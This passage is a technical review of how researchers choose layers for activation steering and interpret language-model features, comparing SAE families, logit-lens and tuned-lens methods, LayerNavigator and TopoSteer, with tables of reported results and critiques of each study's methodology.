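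The choice of SAE can matter as much as the choice of layer. In Gemma-3-1B, word features reach significance in half as many layers with GemmaScope, Google's public set of SAEs, as with BatchTopK, a community set. Someone who used only GemmaScope would conclude that word features do nothing in most of the model.

Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast with LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models. After a deletion, they apply the logit lens at the same layer and check whether the word's rank stays within about twice its old value. The rank stayed within that limit for 96 to 98 percent of LlamaScope features and 62 to 71 percent of GemmaScope features in the Gemma 2 models. They describe this as a difference between SAE families on the same base model. But none of the models they ablated has both LlamaScope and another family, so the difference could come from the models.

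### Easy to understand, hard to use

A feature with a clear description isn't necessarily good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having another model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They compared these scores with steering scores from AxBench.

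The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which means that in a random pair, the more interpretable SAE also steers better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) in SAEs with about 50 active features per token and was gone in those with about 520. It also fell to around zero when the comparison used only the features that most changed the model's next-token confidence.

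A weak correlation makes sense, because the interpretability score depends on what activates a feature, while the steering score depends on how the feature affects the model's output. Arad and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation should vary with depth, but Wang, Hu and colleagues can't show this because they used only one middle layer per model (layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B, 17 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B).

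Successful steering doesn't confirm a feature's label. Lin and colleagues examined features that help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Most of the effective features tracked position in the text rather than harmful intent. In another test, steering a reasoning model with high-entropy features raised its maths score by 4.6 points, but low-entropy features raised it by 3.8 and random ones by 3.6.

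Under good conditions, SAE steering can come close to stronger methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the strength for each feature. For several forums, the AxBench score came close to the published score for LoRA but stayed below the score for prompting.

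The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. The tags may be easier, because prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to them. Unlike Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen found that filtering by output score helped only modestly, which suggests that poor labels caused much of the earlier failure.

Their comparison of two layers doesn't show which depth is better. They chose layer 32 because they expected steering to work well in the second half of the model, and they tuned the whole method there. They picked layer 17 arbitrarily, to check whether the method would work at an earlier layer. They also tried the same range of feature strengths at both layers, although a given strength changes an activation with a small norm more than one with a large norm.

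Whether SAE features steer better than simpler steering vectors depends on the model and the task. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined many SAE features into one vector. For steering sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the best version succeeded 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for CAA, a simpler steering vector. For steering how Gemma-2-2B handles conflicting information, CAA succeeded 60.3 percent of the time, and none of the eight SAE versions did better.

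Steering with SAE features may take more strength at very deep layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict how much strength a feature needs from how closely other features' directions surround its own. The prediction weakened at deep layers in both models they tested, where features often needed more strength than the highest they tried. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found at deep layers. Larger activations there may explain the difference, since Arad and colleagues scaled each change to the size of the feature activations at that layer.

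### Working with the layer that is available

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* shows how released SAEs can limit the choice of layer. It steers models off topic with SAE features and counts how often they correct themselves, writing something like "wait, that's not right" and then giving a better answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the interpretability company Goodfire had released an SAE for layer 50 of 80. The researchers took its feature directions but added them at layer 33, because this gave "higher-quality results".

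They suggest that a change at an earlier layer leaves the model more layers in which to correct it. They also acknowledge that choosing a layer by its results could introduce bias, although they chose layer 33 before their main ablation experiments. "Higher quality" partly means more of the self-correction they wanted to study, so their choice isn't evidence that layer 33 is better for steering in general.

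Despite the drift between layers, some directions from layer 50 evidently kept enough of their meaning at layer 33 to affect what the model wrote. For example, a feature labelled "body positions" made it write about standing and sitting when the question was about probability. The main result doesn't depend on the mismatch. The researchers also made vectors from Wikipedia article titles using layer 33 activations, and with these the model corrected itself in 3.6 percent of answers, compared with 3.8 percent for the SAE features.

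The choice of layer weakens the comparison between models. The four smaller models corrected themselves in fewer than 1 percent of answers, but the study also steered them at a later relative depth. It steered the 70B model at 41 percent depth and the others at 48 to 62 percent, though it describes these depths as similar. The 70B model has 47 layers left to process the change, while Llama-3.1-8B has 13. For Gemma-2-27B, the researchers tried two of the available layers and kept the one with more self-correction. These data can't show how much of the gap in self-correction comes from model size and how much from the layer.

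### Covering every layer

One way to avoid the choice is to train an SAE at every layer, as GemmaScope and LlamaScope do. This allows sweeps across layers, but it gives Gemma-2-2B 425,984 features in 26 unconnected lists. A feature for sarcasm could be number 812 at layer 12 and number 9,340 at layer 13, and nothing in either SAE links the two.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin add the links during training. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), they train the features at each layer to predict the features at the next. The decoder at layer $t$ predicts the next activation, $\hat h_{t+1}$. The next layer's encoder turns this prediction into features, and training reduces the difference from the real ones:

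$$\mathcal{L}_t = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

Training starts at the last layer, whose features have to reproduce the model's output, and works backwards. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links from a feature carry 54.5 percent of its total link weight, compared with 23.1 percent for ordinary SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues followed one feature for praise such as "excellent performance" from layer 14 to layer 17, while other features split, merged or faded out.

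Two older designs also connect layers that are not adjacent. A crosscoder has one set of features that reads from and writes to several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each layer's features need a separate decoder for every layer they write to, so a 26-layer model needs 351 decoders instead of 26.

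Kaneko and colleagues compared these designs on Gemma-2-2B. End-to-end SAEs, which also appear in the table, learn to preserve the model's output as well as the activation:

| Method | Change in sentiment from steering | Output change when features replace one layer | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.161 | 0.083 | 8.2 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.181 | 0.062 | 34.4 |
| Crosscoder | 0.185 | 0.057 | not given |
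| End-to-end SAEs | 0.193 | 0.046 | 50.0 |
| Next-layer prediction | 0.213 | 0.041 | 12.3 |

Predicting the next layer's features gives the best results here, but training takes 1.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs. The steering acts at all layers at once, so there is no need to choose one. But it replaces every activation with an approximation, and the errors build up. The sentiment scores don't measure this damage because each method's baseline is its own unsteered version.

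The truthfulness results are hard to interpret. The reported accuracy gain for GPT-2 Large is 0.498, which would be an implausible 50 percentage points if it is a fraction, or less than one question out of the 163 in the test if it is in percentage points. Kaneko and colleagues also point out that the training rewards the stronger links, and they haven't yet had people check whether linked features mean the same thing.

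Another approach keeps a single SAE but lets it take each token from a different layer. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose the layer where the activation matters most to the prediction of the next token $x_{t+1}$. Their score for layer $\ell$ is

$$s_\ell = h_\ell \cdot \nabla_{h_\ell}\log p(x_{t+1})$$

which estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the activation were zero. They tested this on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B. Their SAE had 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for an ordinary one at layer 11.

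Reconstruction error was higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.13, but putting the reconstructed activations back into the model lowered its next-token loss by 0.20, while the ordinary SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the removal of information that doesn't help the prediction. That may be useful for steering, but it is a drawback for explanation, because a reconstruction that predicts text better than the original model doesn't quite describe what the model does.

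Even with a layer chosen for every token, 87 of the 100 SAE features that Zeng and colleagues examined drew all their activations from a single layer. Anyone interpreting a feature therefore still needs to find out which layer it belongs to. RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns to choose the layer that is easiest to reconstruct, picked the same layer 99.4 percent of the time in their tests. In the same tests, only 8.8 percent of the crosscoders' features were ever active.

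### Asking for a description in words

Newer tools describe activations in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what topic they concern. The training uses activations from several layers, so one oracle can be used at many depths. The user still has to choose a layer, and an oracle can't report information that the model hasn't computed by that layer.

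*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which uses activations from layer 18 throughout, finds that fine-tuned oracles can also fail to report particular concepts that are present in the activations. If an oracle doesn't mention deception at some layer, the reason may be the layer or the oracle, and a linear probe at the same layer would help show which.

Natural language autoencoders, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, need no questions. One language model describes an activation from a chosen layer in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description:

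$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h_\ell))\|^2$$

AV is the model that writes the description, and AR is the model that rebuilds the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions were readable and informative for three Claude models, but that they also made false claims about the input text, and more training didn't reduce how often they did so. The loss partly explains this, because it rewards any wording that lets AR rebuild the activation, whether or not the wording is true.

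A model's reports about its own state need similar caution. *Steering Awareness* trains models to detect vectors added at about 67 percent depth, whereas Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself without such training when steered at layer 33. A correction such as "wait, that's not right" doesn't show that the model could detect anything at layer 33, because reading off-topic text was enough to prompt a restart. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this by giving the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer as if the model had written it. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched test.

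## Predicting the steering layer from the model's own output matrix

A trained probe can find almost any difference between two groups of activations, whether or not later layers use it. The logit lens is more selective because it uses only the directions that the model's output matrix uses to score tokens. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile (LAP) uses the lens to choose steering layers, computing three numbers for each layer without steering the model.

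### Three numbers for each layer

LAP needs prompts with a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", where the answer is "France". Its main number, linear accuracy, is the share of $N$ prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token $t_i$ first at layer $\ell$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

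Each term in the sum is 1 if the top token is correct and 0 otherwise. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing at random would score almost zero.

The second number is the probe gap. Billa trains a small neural network $f_\theta$ at each layer to correct the activation before applying the lens, and calls the resulting accuracy $A_{\text{mlp}}$:

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + f_\theta(h_\ell), \qquad \Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$$

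A large gap means that the network can recover the answer from the activation, but the output matrix can't yet read it.

The third number is sensitivity to small random changes:

$$\lambda(\ell) = \frac{1}{10\,s}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\big\|F(h_\ell + s\,u_j) - F(h_\ell)\big\|$$

$F$ maps an activation to logits through the remaining layers and the output matrix. Each of the ten $u_j$ is a random direction of length 1, and the step size $s$ is 1 percent of the activation's length. Billa expects steering to be unpredictable where $\lambda$ is high.

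Measuring linear accuracy takes one pass through the model per prompt, plus a multiplication by the output matrix at each layer. Billa estimates that a steering sweep of a 32-layer model takes about 30 times as much compute.

### Arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B

One of Billa's five main concept families consists of 831 sums such as "2 + 5 =". To make a steering vector, Billa averaged the activations on 74 prompts with the answer 9 and subtracted the average on 546 prompts with other answers. Adding this vector to the activations on the other prompts should make the model more likely to answer 9, and the steering effect $\Delta P$ is the rise in the probability of that answer.

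| Layer, counted from 0 | Logit lens accuracy | Accuracy with the network | Sensitivity $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 1,038 |
| 19 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 958 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 880 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 807 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 699 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 583 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 | 415 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 | 1,469 |

The lens gives no correct answers up to layer 19 and does best at layer 23. Layer 23 is also the oracle layer, where steering raises the probability of 9 by 0.130. The network already recovers 88 percent of the answers at layer 18, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer layer 23.

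In a separate comparison with the middle of the model, steering raised the probability by 0.239 at layer 23 and by only 0.006 at layer 13. Billa doesn't explain why the effect at layer 23 is almost twice as large in this comparison.

Across layers, sensitivity has a rank correlation of −0.99 with the steering effect on arithmetic, compared with 0.72 for lens accuracy. But $\lambda$ measures the response per unit of added length, and this response tends to fall as activations get longer with depth. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than depth.

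### Why alignment should predict the effect

Let $C$ stand for the final normalisation followed by the output matrix. If a vector $d$ passes to the output unchanged, then

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d)$$

and $C(d)$ shows which tokens the vector favours. Suppose it raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and leaves the other logits alone. The odds of "Paris" then grow by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, which takes a probability of 1 percent to about 7 percent.

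The measurements broadly fit this. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for continents ranks its target token third in the vocabulary and raises that token's probability by 0.198. The vector for odd and even numbers ranks its target around 15,000th and has almost no effect.

However, the formula leaves out how later layers respond to the vector. That hardly matters near the output, but a vector added at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B passes through 12 more layers. The argument therefore explains why an aligned vector should work late in the model, but it doesn't show that an unaligned vector must fail earlier.

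In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the alignment matters at different depths. They had models choose among 15 tools, such as an alarm and a weather service. To switch the choice, they subtracted the average activation for the original tool from the average for the target tool and added the result at the last token of the prompt. They then removed the part of this vector that directly raises the score of the target tool's name, and rescaled the rest to the original length.

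At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched. At the middle layers where the steering vector had its largest advantage over raising the name's score, 92 to 100 percent of the switches remained. So alignment with the output accounts for nearly all of the switching at the last layer and very little of it at those middle layers.

Even so, the full vector switched more tools at the last layer than at those middle layers, at the strength Wu and colleagues used for the comparison. But last-layer steering can change only the next token, so it couldn't switch a model from `get_weather` to `get_news`. Both names begin with "get", and the model then completed the original name.

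### Three regimes

Billa uses the two accuracies to sort each layer into one of three regimes:

| Regime | Accuracy with the network | Logit lens accuracy | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | Low | No steering method works |
| Present but not aligned | High | Low | Mean-difference steering fails, but SAE features might work |
| Aligned | High | High | Mean-difference steering works |

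Arithmetic is in the middle regime at layer 18 and in the aligned regime by layer 23. For sequences such as days of the week, the network passes 50 percent accuracy at layer 1, but the lens doesn't pass 10 percent until layer 19. For analogies and word changes such as plurals, the lens passes 10 percent before the network passes 50 percent, so the lens doesn't lag.

The line between "absent" and "present" depends on what the network can learn by itself. It has about 2.4 million parameters, and at layer 1 it may have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday. A useful control would be to train it to give an arbitrary wrong successor for each item. If the network learned these equally well, its accuracy on the real sequences wouldn't show that the model had computed the answer.

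Billa places all five families in the middle regime at layer 15, with network accuracy above 0.7. This can't be right for word changes and analogies, whose highest accuracies at any layer are 0.647 and 0.629. Billa also didn't test whether SAE features work in the middle regime.

### Which concepts can be steered

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and gave them similar numbers of prompts. Peak lens accuracy then predicted the largest steering effect well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models and up to 24 families. Much of this comes from a floor effect, because concepts that the lens never reads mostly can't be steered either. The last column leaves those concepts out:

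| Model | All two-answer families | Families with peak lens accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 families) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14) |

In Gemma, lens accuracy is good for ruling concepts out, since no family whose accuracy peaked below 0.1 had a steering effect above 0.024. It is worse at ranking the rest. "Plant or animal" peaks at 0.489 and "Europe or Asia" at 0.411, but "Plant or animal" has only a fifth of the steering effect.

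The correlation across the five main families was just 0.18. Billa attributes this low correlation to differences in the number of answers and in the number and wording of prompts. The concepts people want to steer in practice will also differ in these ways.

Lens accuracy may also partly measure how well models have learned a concept. Scores from Gemma-2-2B predict steering in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama's own scores do (0.88 compared with 0.91). In Gemma, the lens rarely finds the right answer on prompts that the model gets wrong. Comparing lens accuracy with the model's ordinary accuracy would show whether the lens helps predict if a concept can be steered, beyond what ordinary accuracy already predicts.

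### Which layer to use

For choosing a layer, Billa compared the lens with a trained probe and with a fixed rule of always using layer 24, the second to last. The table gives the rise in the target token's probability in Gemma-2-2B. The lens column excludes the final layer, and Billa omitted the probe for families with fewer than ten target prompts:

| Family | Oracle layer | Highest lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Trained probe |
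|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not given |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not given |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens nearly matches the oracle in every family, but always steering at layer 24 achieves, on average, 94 percent of the oracle's effect. Most of the gain over the middle layer therefore comes from steering late rather than from measuring each concept. Two of the five results also rest on very few examples, since the target averages use four prompts for word changes and three for analogies.

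With the final layer included, the lens matches or nearly matches the oracle in only four of the five families. For geography it picks the final layer, layer 25, where steering has 0.1 percent of the oracle effect. This may be a measurement error. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own output, so its accuracy there should equal the model's. For geography, however, the lens is 28 percent accurate at layer 25, while the model is 60 percent accurate.

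Billa attributes odd results at the last layer to a normalisation mismatch, but the final normalisation is the correct one there. Normalising the vector twice, or reading it one layer too early, could explain the results instead.

Depth also accounts for part of the correlation between lens accuracy and steering, since both are near zero in early layers and rise late. Across the 130 combinations of layer and family, the rank correlation is 0.78, and an ordinary correlation that controls for layer number is 0.51. For geography alone, the controlled correlation is 0.37, which isn't statistically significant. Even 0.51 may be too high, because the control only removes the effect of steady change with depth, and lens accuracy jumps after about layer 17.

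Billa's evidence against trained probes is weaker than it looks. A probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. But Billa's description suggests that the probe had to separate target prompts from the rest. If so, always guessing "not the target" would be 98 percent accurate on sequences, where only 10 of 433 prompts are targets. The layer the probe chose also gave 87 percent of the oracle effect on arithmetic.

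### Raw lens or tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for drift between layers, so it might be expected to choose better. In Gemma-2-2B it mostly chose worse. Each cell gives the chosen layer and its share of the oracle effect, this time with the final layer included:

| Family | Oracle layer | Raw logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
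| Sequences | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

Billa explains this by saying that the model reads a steering vector through its own output matrix, without the tuned lens's learned correction. The tuned lens's training also supports this explanation. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can learn to predict an answer from anything that correlates with that answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites evidence that the lens tends to skip intermediate steps and predict the final answer. It can therefore be accurate at a layer where the answer isn't yet in a form that steering can use.

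Leaving out the final layer would make the comparison between the two lenses fairer. Doing so makes the raw lens work on geography and might do the same for the tuned lens on arithmetic, but Billa reports only the geography result.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates what the remaining layers do to a change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, defines it as an average over 1,000 prompts, over every token position $t$, and over that position and all later ones, $t'$:

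$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, then applying the normalisation and output matrix $W_U$, gives the tokens that the activation tends to promote, now or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. To estimate the effect of a steering vector $d$, one would use $W_U J_\ell d$ instead of $W_U d$.

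The Jacobian lens points to earlier layers than Billa's method does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is most informative at about 38 to 92 percent of depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the final few layers, it mostly shows the next word. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that steering with the lens's directions also works best in a continuous band of middle layers. Billa's comparison doesn't include the Jacobian lens, so whether it picks better layers for mean-difference vectors is an open question.

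### Late layers and middle layers

Billa's best layers for Gemma-2-2B were 22 to 24 of 26, and steering at layer 13 did almost nothing. Other researchers scored whole replies and found that earlier layers worked better. *DIAL* (2026), a trained steering method, did best at layer 12 of the same model, scoring 0.907 on one set of concepts. Its score was 0.091 lower at layer 16 and 0.269 lower at layer 20. In Xu's sweep for explaining by analogy, the best layer of the instruction-tuned version was 9.

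These results can all be right, because the researchers were trying to change different things. Making "Paris" the next word requires pushing the model towards one token, and near the output there is little computation left to undo that. Making a whole reply cheerful or full of analogies requires different words at every point, so later layers have to combine the vector with the text. LAP suits the first task much better because it measures only readiness for the next token.

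Other experiments suggest that late steering does work differently. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors added at most layers shift the final activations in similar directions, but a vector added at the last layer shifts them in a different direction.

But the two kinds of steering overlap. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered models towards joy and other traits and found that, at high strength, the most likely next tokens were mostly related to the trait. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared steering vectors with the rows of the input and output matrices to explain which layers work well for steering, but the pattern it describes did not hold in the Qwen model it tested.

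Billa tested only one behaviour, refusal, and the result is inconclusive. Removing refusals from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct worked at layer 13 of 16 and failed at layer 0, but steering was already effective from layer 8. For this test Billa also replaced lens accuracy with how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. Hundia and colleagues note in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that LAP doesn't suit behaviours such as sycophancy, which have no single correct token, but that a score from paired examples does. Billa suggests using the first token of a longer answer, or a set of related tokens, but hasn't tested either systematically.

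### Answers and instructions

The length of the output can't be the whole explanation, because some vectors change short answers from early layers. For tasks such as giving a word's past tense, *Steerable but Not Decodable* subtracted the mean activation on bare prompts from the mean activation on prompts with worked examples. The resulting function vectors worked best in early layers, often 2 to 8, while the logit lens could usually read the answers only in layers near the end. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best steering layer averaged 13.8, and the answer was first readable at layer 24.

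This contradicts Billa's claim that mean-difference steering fails where the lens can't decode the concept. The likely reason is that a function vector carries an instruction, such as "give the past tense", and later layers compute the answer. When the study applied the output matrix to the vectors, on average at most 3.5 percent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that such vectors have almost no effect in late layers, while simple differences between word embeddings work best there.

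The most dramatic cases in *Steerable but Not Decodable* are less convincing. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital city 88 percent of the time, but the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6 percent of the time, or 7.8 percent after steering. The study counted a capital anywhere in the next five tokens as a success, whereas the lens shows only the next token, and the capital probably came a word or two later. This mismatch doesn't affect the finding that steering works at early layers, but the study also tried multipliers from 0.5 to 5 and kept the best, while Billa's main tests add each vector at its original length.

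The multiple-choice tests by Hundia and colleagues also separate the effect of a vector's content from the effect of answer length. Each answer is a single letter, but A and B match the behaviour equally often, so a vector can't succeed by always favouring one letter. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 21 of 42 raised the share of short-sighted choices from 24 to 98 percent, as high as at any layer in the sweep. The sweep stopped at layer 31, but later layers could have added only about two percentage points.

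It therefore seems more useful to ask whether a vector carries a particular answer or changes how the model reaches one. The multimodal study of emotions gives another reason for caution, since steering peaked a few layers before the emotion's name appeared in the lens output.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same mean-difference method to make two kinds of vector for one model. One kind would encode a fixed answer, such as "Paris", and the other would change behavior, for example by making the model agree with the user. They would add each vector to the same tokens at every layer, at several strengths set as fractions of the activation's norm, and score it on a single next token and on a full reply. For the behavior vector, the single token could be a multiple-choice answer letter, balanced across questions.

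If the conflict comes from how steering is scored, both vectors should work best in late layers when scored on one token and in middle layers when scored on full replies. If it comes from the vectors' content, the "Paris" vector should work best in late layers and the conduct vector in middle layers, whichever score is used. If the best layer is at a similar depth in all four cases, the conflict probably comes from differences in models, prompts or steering strength.

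Two studies have already run parts of this experiment. Ayyub and Strand scored steering in Qwen3-14B both by the first token's logits and by having a model judge full replies. Hundia and colleagues swept layers for single-letter answers and full replies on the same five behaviours and three models, but built separate vectors for the two settings. Using the same vectors in both settings, and adding some that carry a fixed answer, would complete the experiment.

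## Ranking layers from the examples used to build the steering vector

Several methods score layers using the activations already collected to build a mean-difference vector, without any trial steering. Unlike Billa's logit-lens method, they also suit behaviours with no single correct next token. Other methods, such as the one in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, train a selector on the results of trial steering.

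### Separation and agreement

When steering several layers at once, there are too many possible sets of layers to test. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each layer by adding two measures: discriminability, which is how well the positive and negative examples separate, and consistency, which is how closely the pairs agree on a direction.

For discriminability, only an activation's position along the steering vector matters. Let $B$ be the scatter between the groups, which is the sum over all examples of the squared distance from their group's average to the overall average. Let $W$ be the scatter within the groups, which uses the distance from each example to its own group's average. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$ and $v_\ell$ is the average difference, then

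$$D_\ell = \frac{B}{B+W}, \qquad C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i \cdot v_\ell}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|v_\ell\|}, \qquad S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell$$

Neither part can exceed 1. $D_\ell$ is close to 1 when the groups lie far apart compared with their own spread, and $C_\ell$ is 1 when every pair differs in exactly the same direction. LayerNavigator steers the layers with the highest totals.

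Consistency is clearly relevant to mean-difference steering, because an average of differences that point in many directions represents none of them well. The case for discriminability is weaker, because it measures how easily the concept can be read along one direction, and probes have proved a poor guide for choosing among the later layers.

Another score, the discriminability index $d'$, measures almost the same thing. It is the distance between the group averages along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two groups of equal size,

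$$D_\ell = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2+4}$$

so $d'$ and $D_\ell$ put layers in the same order when computed from the same activations. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that $d'$ reliably identified the best layer for five multiple-choice behaviours in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

Agrawal found that the layers with the highest $d'$ recover most of the best layer's gain on multiple-choice questions. For full replies, ranking layers by $d'$ worked best when the activations were averaged over the tokens. It worked worst when they came from only the last token, and in Qwen even the three highest-ranked layers then fell far short of the best one.

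### How close LayerNavigator comes to the best layer

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, compared LayerNavigator's choice with a full sweep. They used Yes/No questions about personas, such as being conscientious or wanting to improve oneself. The table shows how many layers separated the chosen layer from the best one for mean-difference vectors:

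| Model | Religion following | Conscientiousness | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 23 | 1 |

The chosen layer was within two layers of the best in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, it was 23 layers away, but this may have made very little difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B already gave the conscientious answer a probability of 0.94 without steering, so no layer could have raised that probability by more than 0.06.

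LayerNavigator did worse with some other kinds of vector. When Le and Le built vectors for Qwen3-14B from the direction in which the activations vary most, LayerNavigator's choice was 7 to 16 layers from the best layer.

They also tested whether rewording the training examples changed the chosen layer. Three attack programs swapped in synonyms, added typos or replaced words with others that fit the context, selecting the changes that weakened steering most. With mean-difference vectors, the chosen layer moved by an average of about four layers across the nine cases.

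The distance to the best layer grew much more in some cases, such as in Qwen3-14B, where it rose from 1 or 2 layers to between 9 and 17. LayerNavigator's choice moved by only 1 to 5 layers there, so most of the increase must come from the best layer moving. No fixed layer would have suited both the clean and the altered text, although Le and Le describe this as a failure of layer selection. The attacks search for harmful changes, so ordinary typing errors and rewording would probably have less effect.

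### Scoring a layer by the length of a tree

Nguyen and colleagues argue that LayerNavigator overlooks the extent of the differences. Consistency depends only on direction, so it doesn't distinguish a pair whose activations are 1 unit apart from a pair 10 units apart. Their method, TopoSteer, treats each pair's difference $\delta_i$ as a point and finds the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points. This network is a minimum spanning tree, and the layer's score is its total length:

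$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \sum_{e \in \text{tree}} \text{length}(e)$$

With 700 pairs, the tree has 699 links. The tree is connected to topology because, as the distance at which two points count as joined increases, separate clusters merge at exactly the lengths of these links. Before taking differences, TopoSteer divides each entry of the activations by its standard deviation at that layer so that a few large entries don't dominate the score.

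A small invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose that activations have two entries and that there are four pairs. The positive examples average (2, 0) and the negative examples average (−2, 0), which makes the steering vector (4, 0). The four individual differences are

$$(4+s,\,0), \quad (4-s,\,0), \quad (4,\,s), \quad (4,\,-s)$$

and each pair's deviation from the average is shared equally between its two activations. The spread $s$ is 1 at layer A and 3 at layer B.

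Along the steering vector, $B$ is 32 at both layers, because each of the eight activations belongs to a group whose average is 2 from the centre. $W$ equals $s^2$, so discriminability is 32/33 at layer A and 32/41 at layer B. The four differences form the corners of a square with sides $s\sqrt{2}$ long, and the tree uses three of those sides.

| Invented example | Layer A, spread 1 | Layer B, spread 3 |
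|---|---|---|
| Discriminability | 0.970 | 0.780 |
| Consistency | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| LayerNavigator's score | 1.955 | 1.680 |
| TopoSteer's tree length | 4.24 | 12.73 |

LayerNavigator would choose layer A and TopoSteer would choose layer B, although both layers have the same steering vector. These figures leave out TopoSteer's rescaling. Including it changes the tree lengths to 6.7 and 8.9, which narrows the gap but does not change their order.

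Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if the group averages stay fixed and the spread grows by a factor $\sigma$, the tree length grows in proportion to $\sigma$, while discriminability falls as $B/(B+\sigma^2 W)$. The two scores can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the theorem doesn't show which order is better for steering.

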